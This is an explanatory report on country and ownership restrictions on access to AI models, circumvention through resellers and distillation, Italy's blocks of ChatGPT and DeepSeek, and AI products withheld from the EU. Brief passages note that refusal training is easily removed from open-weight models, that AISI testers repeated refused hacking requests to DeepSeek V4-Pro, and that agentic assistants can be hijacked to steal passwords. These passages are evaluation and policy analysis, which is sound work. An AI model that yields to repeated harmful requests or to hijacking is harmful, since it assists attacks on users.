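# Cross-border restrictions on access to AI models: effects on the spread of capability and on safety practice

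## What a restriction on model access is

A restriction on access to an AI model is any measure that stops people or companies from using it because of their location, nationality or ownership. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, does not offer its services in China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does not serve Chinese-owned companies, wherever they operate. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models. China also has its own barriers to foreign online services.

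Those who impose such rules usually want to keep valuable or dangerous capability away from rivals. Anthropic gives a typical argument in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025): a firm controlled by an authoritarian state may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its managers object, and it could use American models to build military applications or train competing models. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that blocks rarely stop determined users, but raise the cost of access and so create a profitable market for whoever can lower it. Both views can be right about different users, so the effect of a rule depends largely on whom it shuts out and how capability still reaches them.

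A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so a model stops being a frontier model once enough better ones exist. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single capability score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scores 126. A model that OpenAI released for anyone to download for free in August 2025 scores 141.

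The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks the levels of access that companies grant to their models from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model to itself. The next levels are use through an app or website, and then through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets software send requests to a model its developer runs. At all these levels, the developer can refuse a customer at any time. It loses that control with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run a model once its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are published. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but others survive elsewhere, so an access restriction works only on closed models.

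Who runs the model also matters for safety. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, and several of them depend on control over access. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists monitoring, automatic screening of requests and banning users among the measures a developer loses by publishing the weights. A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training when its weights are published, but others can often undo it easily. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on hacking tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers repeated the request a few times.

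### Who imposes a restriction, and what it tests

A provider can restrict its own service by location, as OpenAI does. OpenAI publishes a list of places where it supports its API and keeps no separate list of exclusions, so any country not on the list is unsupported. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block an account used from such a place, and customers from supported countries may have trouble logging in while they travel there. A location check is easy to run, but it can lock out a paying customer on a business trip and let in a resident of an unsupported country whose traffic passes through a server abroad.

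A location test also misses a company that sets up a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic raised this problem in September 2025 and added an ownership test. It now refuses any entity that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, even if the entity operates in a country Anthropic otherwise serves. Ownership takes more work to establish than location because it may run through several layers of holding companies, and a corporate ownership test doesn't cover individuals who buy access themselves.

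The provider's government can also restrict access, usually through an export control, which is a rule that requires a licence before a technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The order of June 12, 2026 applied by nationality and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. A billing address does not show a customer's nationality, so Americans lost access too, although the order exempted them, at least until they could be distinguished from foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that AI developers and their customers now need to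 consider internal controls for establishing users' nationality.

Finally, the government at the receiving end can block a foreign service. China filters foreign websites through the Great Firewall, and its rules make it illegal to provide an AI service there without a filing and a security assessment. This is again a location test, but it applies to the service rather than the customer. How much it limits access depends on enforcement. According to Qian, the Chinese government currently has little interest in stopping its developers from using American models, while Anthropic works hard to stop them with phone checks, card checks and, since April 2026, identity documents and live selfies from selected users.

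### Four channels around a restriction

A domestic substitute is a model built inside the restricted country to replace the foreign one. It is the most secure channel, since no foreigner can withdraw it, but also the hardest to establish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the country also needs the chips and the engineers. China can do this, but most of the countries missing from OpenAI's list cannot, or at least not at the frontier. The developer and its government decide what safeguards the substitute has.

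Countries without such an industry can download an open-weight model from elsewhere without permission, though they need hardware to run it. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI put the lag of two recent Chinese models at 4 to 7 months on hacking skills alone. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the same model can be a foreign import for users in Iran and a domestic substitute for users in China.

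Circumvention is the use of a model by people or firms that its provider or a government has excluded. Some use foreign subsidiaries or software that disguises their location. Many buy from resellers, who hold accounts in supported countries and pass requests along. Qian found that resold access to Claude in China often costs a tenth of the official price, partly because resellers split up subscriptions and collect free credits, and partly, developers there say, because they profit from customers' data. Every prompt and answer passes through the reseller's server, but it is not known how many resellers keep and sell these records.

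Buyers also may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers in the code behind 187 research papers and tested three of the popular ones in depth. The researchers sent set questions to 24 endpoints, each a single model sold by a single reseller, and compared the answers with the known response patterns of many models. Eleven of the 24 failed this identity check, which was right 96% of the time on endpoints whose true identity was known. Two of the three resellers appeared to answer requests for GPT-5 with a small, cheap Chinese model. Not every mismatch was a downgrade, since two endpoints for one Google model seemed to run its successor. But another mismatch could mean much lower accuracy, as one Google model answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.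 The paper does not extend these rates to the 14 resellers it left untested, and its results do not justify doing so.

When a reseller passes on the real model, the provider's training and filters still apply to each request. Monitoring is weaker, because the provider sees the reseller's account but not the person making the request, and if that account is banned, the reseller gets another.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Unlike the other channels, it gives ordinary users nothing until a developer has obtained the outputs, trained on them and released the result. If the stronger model is closed to the developer's country, the developer has to get the outputs through circumvention, and the new model reaches the public as a domestic substitute or an open-weight model. Distillation is best thought of as a way to speed up those two channels.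 A provider may therefore worry about resold access even when the individual buyers are harmless.

### One model, three gaps

A capability gap is the time between the first model to reach a level of performance and the first model at that level available to the restricted group. A country can have several gaps at once, depending on the kind of access. Suppose a closed model appears in month 0 and its provider excludes country X. An open-weight model from a third country matches it in month 4, and a developer in X matches it in month 7. Resold access exists from the first day, with the faults just described. The numbers are illustrative, though a four-month wait for open weights is close to the recent average.

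| User in country X | Channels it can use | First equal model (illustrative) | Gap (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Resold access, open weights, domestic substitute | Month 0, if the reseller is honest | 0 months on paper |
| Bank | Open weights, domestic substitute | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Defence ministry | Domestic substitute | Month 7 | 7 months |

The hobbyist can tolerate a bad answer and puts few secrets in prompts. In practice, the hobbyist gets the frontier model on some days and a much weaker one on others, often without being able to tell which, although there is nominally no gap.

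A bank cannot buy access this way because it needs a contract, an invoice and some assurance about where its customers' data go. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, individuals without a transparent identity ran 15, only one had a valid corporate registration, and four have since closed. An open-weight model suits the bank far better because it can run on the bank's own machines with no data returning to the developer, and the developer cannot later change it or take it away. So the bank waits until month 4. In reality it would wait somewhat longer, because banks test software before they rely on it.

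We assume here that the defence ministry accepts only a model built by a domestic developer under the ministry's supervision, because it fears hidden flaws in foreign weights. It therefore waits until month 7. If it ran the foreign model on isolated computers instead, its gap would fall to four months, the same as the bank's, without any change in the restriction.

Suppose the provider shuts down all resale. The hobbyist's gap rises from zero to four months, while the bank and the ministry are not directly affected. If the restriction was meant to hold back the ministry, the crackdown has so far affected the wrong user. But if the domestic developer was using the same resold accounts to collect training data for distillation, its model might slip from month 7 to month 9, and the ministry would wait longer. The effect of tighter enforcement on a state therefore depends heavily on how much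 that state's developers gain from distillation, which is disputed.

The gap remains in month 7. By then the ministry has a model equal to the one the closed developers had seven months earlier, but those developers have since built better ones.

### The missing comparison

In real cases the dates are not laid out this clearly, and even good dates would not show what the restriction caused. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products from China spurred the growth of models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. This is plausible, but several other things were happening at the same time, and we would need to know how these companies would have fared if OpenAI had served China all along.

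Even if OpenAI had opened its service to Chinese customers, China's filing requirement and the Great Firewall might have kept it out of the mass market, giving Alibaba and Baidu much the same protection. Analysts who ignore this will attribute too much of the growth in domestic models to OpenAI's restriction. American chip controls can cause the opposite error. Since October 2022 the United States has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes domestic substitutes slower to build and more expensive to run, so a restriction on models can look more effective than it is.

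The general pace of progress in the field can also make almost any restriction seem to have failed. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That is about the same, given the margins of error, as the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. A country that lost access to every American API on the day GPT-5 came out could therefore have had a model about as capable within nine months. This doesn't mean that the loss did no harm, since the country might otherwise have been using something better by then. It also doesn't mean that the loss led to the development of the substitute.

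Price also makes the effect of a restriction harder to measure. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Many developers would choose the cheaper model even if they had access to both, so a count of Chinese firms using Chinese models will include firms that would have chosen them on price anyway.

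Each case needs a comparison group that resembles the restricted one but kept its access. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) used old versions of OpenAI's list of supported countries, recovered from an internet archive, to separate countries with legal access to ChatGPT from those without it. This allowed a comparison of scientific preprints from both groups before and after the chatbot's release. The preprints from before the release show how far the two groups already differed. However, the countries OpenAI leaves out are not a random sample, and something else that changed in them at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the restriction.

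Open-weight models make this kind of comparison unreliable. If exclusion led Chinese developers to build strong models and release the weights, users in France and Brazil benefited too. Researchers comparing China with Brazil would find little difference and might conclude that the restriction had no effect, even though it had changed which models were available in both countries.

The effect on safety practice is even harder to measure. A safety norm is a practice that developers or governments treat as expected, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release. Only a few dozen companies in the world are in a position to follow or ignore one at the frontier, so researchers can't average over thousands of cases as they can with preprints. They have to look at what a particular company did before and after it lost or withdrew access, and whether a similar company elsewhere was doing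 the same thing without the restriction.

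## Italy's blocks of ChatGPT and DeepSeek

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks from March 31, 2023, after the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. France, Austria and Spain have the same European privacy law but kept the service, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people in nearby countries. Such comparisons are rarely possible with access restrictions. In January 2025 the Garante acted against the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek on similar grounds, but DeepSeek responded very differently from OpenAI.

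### What the Garante demanded and what OpenAI changed

On March 20, 2023, a security flaw let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal details for about nine hours. The Garante then opened an inquiry, but its complaints went beyond the leak. According to its announcement, reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, OpenAI gave no information to the people whose data it collected and had no apparent legal basis for gathering so much personal data to train its models. The Garante also objected that ChatGPT got facts about people wrong and that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

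The March 30 order required OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. OpenAI complied by refusing connections from Italian internet addresses. The Decoder (2023) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. Users could get around the block with a VPN, software that routes a connection through another country.

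By April 7 OpenAI had met the Garante's board by video, offered in writing to cooperate and asked the Garante to lift the order. Four days later, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT. It had to give people in Italy a way to object to that use, and a way to have false statements about them corrected, or erased where correction was technically impossible. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data and rely instead on their consent or on "legitimate interest", which in European law lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. Italian users also had to pass an age gate. The other two conditions,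 a plan for stricter age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days early. OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, shown it to people before they registered and added an online form for opting out. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI applied its changes across Europe, although the Garante had requested several of them only for people connecting from Italy. Some of the new information also went to users outside Europe, according to the Garante's statement in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

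These changes helped users but required little of OpenAI. The Garante did not make it retrain a model, delete its training data or stop collecting more. The age gate relied on whatever age the user typed in. The Garante also did not resolve its most serious complaint, which was about the legal basis for training. It only required OpenAI to choose a different justification, and kept the right to examine that later. In the decision of November 2, 2024 that ended the inquiry, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. The company said it would appeal.

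### What programmers did without ChatGPT

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, keeps a public, time-stamped record of much of their work. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first estimate from these records in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the block was still in force. A year later, they replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024).

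Both papers use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Italy when the block began and subtracts the change over the same days in countries that kept ChatGPT. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the approach of Easter. It assumes that, without the block, Italy would have changed in the same way as the comparison countries. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the block.

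The 2023 paper covers 8,193 users in Italy, Austria and France. It mainly measures whether a user published a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the last Monday and Tuesday before the block with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of a release rose by 0.2 percentage points in Austria and France and fell by about 1.0 point in Italy, a difference of 1.2 points. The average chance was 2.4%, so they reported that output had fallen by around half. They found no effect over the next three working days.

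The data are too thin to support that headline. In a sample of this size, a 2.4% chance of publishing a release on an ordinary day amounts to roughly two dozen Italians with a listed organisation, so a dozen people delaying a release would produce the whole result. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a tenth to about nine-tenths. Broader measures, such as the number of code changes, showed no statistically significant fall, and users without a listed organisation showed no effect.

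Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed this to Italians spending those two days looking for a way round the block. They used figures from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without it. Compared with that estimate, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a scale from 0 to 100 on the first working day, and the increase faded over the next three days. Tor is free software that hides where a connection comes from, and its unlisted entry points, called bridges, are harder for a firewall to detect. Italian use of bridges rose by roughly a tenth that week, while ordinary Tor use barely changed. This is good evidence that many Italians wanted a workaround, but much weaker evidence that they found one, because people who search for VPNs don't necessarily use them and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use.

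The fall in output disappeared in the 2024 version. Kreitmeir and Raschky expanded the sample to over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They measured whether each user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, over four working days before the block and four after. Overall, the only significant change was that Italians closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project). The daily chance of closing one fell by about 0.45 percentage points, from an average of 1.4%.

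Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, against an average of 23%, and a measure of how many of their proposed changes project owners accepted rose by nearly half. Users with older accounts worked about as much as before but closed fewer issues.

Losing ChatGPT may have helped beginners by sparing them its errors. The paper cites an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. A beginner who pastes in a wrong answer may spend longer fixing it than writing the code would have taken. Kreitmeir and Raschky also say that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The rise in accepted changes is the strongest finding because it holds up after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. The rise in the amount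 of work and the fall in issues closed by experienced users are less certain after that correction. Account age is also a crude measure of skill, since a veteran programmer who joined GitHub in 2019 counts as inexperienced.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the same method and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They measured productivity as each user's total of new projects, code changes and proposals to change other people's code. Italian productivity fell by 6.4% during the block, and less experienced developers depended most on ChatGPT for their output. Italians also took up fewer new programming languages. Once ChatGPT came back, they did 9.6% more reviewing and discussing of other people's work.

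The two studies disagree partly because they cover different lengths of time. Four working days are too few to see a project slow down, and the benefit to beginners in Kreitmeir and Raschky's data peaked two days after the block began. Bonabi and colleagues' longer window is better for measuring lasting output. But their measure consists mostly of code changes, which made up 5.3 of the 5.9 actions an average Italian user recorded each week, and it counts bad changes the same as good ones. Perhaps ChatGPT helped beginners write more code, but project owners accepted a smaller share of it. That would fit both the lower volume over a month and the higher quality over four days. It would not explain why Kreitmeir and Raschky also found beginners doing more work during the block, so the results still partly conflict.

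### What investors made of it

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK, matched by industry, size and profitability. It classed firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as exposed, because ChatGPT can help with many of their employees' tasks. It then compared the gap between exposed and other firms in Italy with the same gap abroad. By that measure, exposed Italian firms fell about 9% behind during the block, and younger and smaller firms also did worse than older and larger ones.

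Exposed firms in Italy did about 4 points worse than other firms, while exposed firms abroad did 4.7 points better over the same weeks. The 9% effect is the gap between these results, not a loss of 9% of the firms' value. More than half of it is a gain that exposed Italian firms missed, which may still be a cost of the block but is harder to attribute to it.

The timing also raises doubts. In a simple comparison within Italy, exposed shares were 1.5% behind the rest three days after the announcement and 5.5% behind by the end of the block. Investors normally react faster to surprising public news, so the slow decline may have had other causes. If lost working time had been the problem, one would expect the shares to recover once ChatGPT came back, but they did not recover noticeably in the following two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in how Italy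 would regulate AI, which seems more convincing. The Italian market as a whole did not move measurably.

The paper tests one rival explanation, that exposed firms react more strongly to any bad news about Italy. But exposed firms did not fall behind when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for the country in August 2022.

Data on financial analysts give a clearer view of everyday use. Bertomeu and colleagues compared analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies, so news about a company affected both groups. During the block, the chance that an analyst in Italy issued a forecast for a company in a given month fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the foreign analysts. The paper was published in a journal two years later as *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025). Its abstract focuses on analysts and market information.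 It includes the further finding that forecasts by analysts in Italy became less accurate, but omits the 9% figure.

### What four weeks cannot show

All these figures come from a short interruption that people expected to end. Four weeks is too short to build a domestic substitute, and few companies would switch suppliers while OpenAI was openly negotiating its return. A country that expects to lose access permanently faces a different choice, so the Italian results are a poor guide to what happened in China or Russia.

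Italians could also still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology and was more useful than ChatGPT for many programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Google's Bard chatbot as another alternative, but Bertomeu and colleagues note that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 2023. The papers therefore measure the effect of losing ChatGPT while some substitutes were still available.

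If many Italians kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, each result also averages them with people who lost access, and probably understates the effect on those who did. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, while a volunteer writing public code at home can install one in minutes. GitHub's public records are therefore more informative about people who could easily evade the block than about a bank or a ministry.

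ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it, and few firms had built it into their work. A similar block would probably do more damage now, but we can't estimate how much more from the 2023 data.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's free chatbot app became a worldwide success in January 2025. On January 28 the Garante asked the company what personal data it collected, for what purpose and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply completely insufficient, and on January 30 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

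DeepSeek's answer was legally weak, because European privacy rules cover any company that offers a service to people in the EU, wherever its offices are. But DeepSeek had no branch in the EU, so the Garante could do little to make it pay a fine. A year after issuing the order, the Garante had not announced an end to it.

South Korea's privacy regulator raised similar concerns within days of the Garante, and this time DeepSeek cooperated. It appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and accepted the regulator's advice to suspend new downloads from February 15. People who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a firm linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.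 DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, published a privacy policy in Korean and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. Downloads resumed on April 28.

DeepSeek later made a concession in Italy too, but to a different authority, the competition regulator, which had not blocked its service. In January 2026 the regulator closed a case against DeepSeek after the company gave binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its answers could be false.

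### When a block wins changes

Two of these three blocks ended with better privacy practice, and in both the provider had begun to cooperate before it knew everything the regulator would ask for. OpenAI wanted to stay in Italy, and it might have lost the rest of the EU if it had refused the Garante, since French, Spanish and German authorities announced their own investigations while ChatGPT was offline. DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy, which is harder to explain because the EU is a much larger market. The Korean regulator did make it easier for DeepSeek to return, because it didn't cut off existing users and agreed the suspension with the company. In Italy DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, which left little to negotiate. One company's behaviour in two countries is not enough evidence to tell which of these differences mattered most.

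OpenAI would probably have made some of the same changes without a block, since it would still have faced the threat of a fine. The block's clearest effect was to speed them up. While ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy, OpenAI met seven demands within 17 days of receiving the list. After service resumed, the Garante took another 18 months to decide the questions it had left open. A provider that is losing customers every day has a strong reason to settle, though the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because regulators are also slow for their own reasons.

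Such pressure works best when the demands are easy to meet. OpenAI could write a privacy notice and build an opt-out form in a few weeks. None of the Garante's nine measures dealt with jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. If a regulator demanded months of testing or a retrained model, a provider might prefer to stay out of the market, as some have done by withholding products from the EU.

DeepSeek had published the weights of its main models, so an Italian developer who lost the app could still download R1, the model that had made DeepSeek famous, or use it through an American cloud company. This may improve privacy, since neither route sends prompts to China. It does less for safety, because DeepSeek could monitor only the version that the Garante had blocked.

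## Models and features withheld from the European Union

OpenAI cut off access in Italy in 2023 because a regulator had ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Meta and Apple have since kept AI products out of the whole European Union on their own initiative, and both blamed European law. They withheld only particular products, and Europeans could still use ChatGPT, Claude and most other leading models. It is unclear how far the law prevented these releases and how far the companies withheld them to put pressure on regulators.

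### Meta's licence for Llama

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would soon release a multimodal version of Llama, its family of open-weight models, but not in the EU. Multimodal models can work with images, sound or video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) traced the problem to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not its AI Act.

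The dispute was about training data. In May 2024 Meta said it would train future models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram, and it sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. In June regulators told it to pause, then sent it dozens of questions. Meta complained that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

None of this fully explains why Meta withheld a model altogether. Meta told Axios that it needed European data for its products to reflect the region's language and culture. A model trained without such data may suit Europeans less well, but offering one isn't obviously illegal, and Meta went on offering its text-only models in the EU. It also planned to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical data protection law. Meta explained the difference by saying that EU regulators took much longer to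 interpret the law than regulators elsewhere. Such delays make a release harder to plan, but they don't prohibit it. Meta may also have feared questions about the pictures it had already trained on, since photographs often show identifiable people.

Meta's exclusion of the EU took effect with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. Section 1(a) of the licence grants the right to use the model, but Meta's acceptable use policy withholds that right from people who live in the EU and companies with their main place of business there. Meta also blocked downloads from the EU on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as Durner noted at the time in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*.

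People who only use a product built on the model are exempt. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, companies based outside the EU are also exempt. They may build on the models, have staff in their EU offices do the work, and sell the result to European customers. A foreign subsidiary of a European company may do the same if the group's EU companies take no part. A London start-up could therefore build on the new models and sell its product in Berlin, where a local competitor could not build on them.

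Meta's restriction does little for the privacy of Europeans, who encounter the same models in other companies' products. It may reduce Meta's legal exposure, because other companies bring the models to the European market. European software companies bear nearly all of the loss. This could be a way of turning them against the regulators, though that is a guess about Meta's motives.

Meta kept the clause in later versions. It had no effect on Llama 3.3, which handles only text. But the Llama 4 models that Meta released in 2025 all accept images, so the clause excluded European developers from the whole generation, even for work with text. Meta has since released newer models called Muse, and the EU restrictions in its FAQ mention only Llama, so it may have dropped the practice.

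European developers had plenty of alternatives. They could pay for closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic on the same terms as Americans. Those who wanted to run a model on their own machines mostly had to use Chinese ones. The think tank CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* finds that models from DeepSeek and Alibaba dominate worldwide use of open-weight models. It estimates that Mistral, the leading European developer, is 6 to 12 months behind the best American and Chinese systems and charges more for the same amount of text. Some individuals probably used unofficial copies of Llama, since licence terms are hard to enforce once weights are public, but a bank would be very unlikely to take that risk.

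It is not known how many developers switched, or to what. Most lost one supplier among several, so their capability gap must have been close to zero. But a larger share of the open-weight suppliers still available to them was Chinese.

### Apple Intelligence and Siri AI

Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must give other companies access, free of charge, to the same system features its own services use. This duty covers iPhones and iPads but not Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not designated. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules.

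In June 2024 Apple said it did not expect to offer Apple Intelligence, its new set of AI features for writing, images and everyday tasks, to EU users that year. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) quoted Apple's complaint about "regulatory uncertainties". Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called the decision a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple knew it was disabling competition, according to Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*. American iPhone owners got the first features in October 2024. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18.4 brings Apple Intelligence to EU iPhone owners* reported the EU release in April 2025. It is unclear whether Apple changed anything to comply with EU rules.

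The second delay had no end date by early November 2026. On June 8, 2026, Apple presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant, and said it would not offer the new version on iPhones or iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that the Commission's reading of the law would force the company to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and operate other apps. Attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords or photos. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which rivals could use the same features more safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

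The Commission describes the same proposal as a request to be exempt from the DMA for at least 18 months. According to its *EU Citizens Q&A*, nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching, and rivals would get access only with the user's consent. The Commission also argues that an exemption could have entrenched Apple in a young market. The DMA allows gatekeepers to take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

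Both sides therefore agree that Apple could have launched legally if it had opened the iPhone to rivals on the same day, but they disagree about whether this would have been safe. Apple's security worry is reasonable, since an assistant that can spend money and send messages is dangerous if misused. But Apple also had a commercial interest in making this argument, because a head start of up to 18 months on every European iPhone would have been worth a great deal to it.

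| Product | Law blamed | Launch elsewhere | Launch in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Llama models, for EU-based developers | GDPR | September 2024 | None for Llama 3.2 or Llama 4 | More than two years |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | DMA | October 2024 | April 2025 | About half a year |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | DMA | September 2026, with iOS 27 | No date by early November 2026 | Continuing |

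Apple did offer both products on European Macs, which Lefebvre (2026), in *Siri AI en Europe*, explains by the limits of the DMA. Their availability on Macs makes it unlikely that privacy law or the AI Act was the obstacle. mobiFlip (2026), in *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, suspects that Apple hadn't finished Siri AI and that many languages were still missing. But Aymeric (2026), in *Siri AI*, reported that the assistant already answered in French on Macs sold in Europe, so this can't be the whole explanation.

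There is also some evidence that Apple put pressure on the EU deliberately. Aymeric cites a Bloomberg report that Apple knowingly used the missing assistant as leverage over Brussels, and that iPhone owners would have to wait until 2027. In September 2025 Apple had asked the EU to repeal the DMA, citing delays to features such as live translation on AirPods (AP, 2025). The Commission refused, but negotiations over Siri AI continued. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held talks on June 30 that Stanciuc (2026) called constructive. By November mobiFlip was reporting rumours of a settlement.

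Apple has shown in China that it will make large changes to enter a market it wants. *Apple's first AI features reach China in December, after a two-year wait* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Apple trained a separate model with Alibaba's help, left out image generation and accepted a filter that lets the government approve updates to the model. Chinese users still waited about two years for features that Europeans got after half a year. The comparison with the EU is limited because China wanted control over what the assistant produces, whereas the EU wants Apple to give up some control over the iPhone, which may matter more to Apple's business.

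Google has the same duty for Android, but it has kept its Gemini assistant available in Europe, with some features missing, according to mobiFlip. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival assistants into Android, and Bruegel (2026) expected a binding decision by late July. Google stayed in the market while it argued about the terms. It may have had less choice than Apple because Gemini was already on European phones and withdrawing it would have annoyed existing users.

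### Whether a large market exports its rules

Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's Digital Markets Act*, presents the critics' case that companies increasingly delay products or withhold them from the EU, that the Commission can keep changing what counts as compliance, and that the benefits are hard to find. The Commission's 83-page three-year review of the act contains no quantified comparison of costs and benefits, but it does report some gains for small competitors. For example, the number of daily Firefox users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France after the act gave users a choice of browsers.

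The Commission replies that the EU market is large enough to withstand retaliation and that many countries have copied the GDPR. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. Companies accept European rules to keep European customers, then often apply them everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. When Italy requested changes, OpenAI similarly extended them to the rest of Europe.

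Whether EU rules affect users elsewhere depends on how easily a company can split its product by region. Apple designed Trusted System Agent only for devices in the EU, so even a settlement might change nothing for an iPhone owner in Brazil. Safety testing is harder to divide by country because a developer usually trains a model once and sells it worldwide. If the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, users elsewhere benefit too.

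The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers a test of this argument. Thirteen independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all developers of general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for developers of the most advanced models. Under the safety chapter, developers write down how they will manage severe risks and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Before releasing one of these models, they assess it for four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also protect the weights from theft and report their assessments and any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

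Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and none of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

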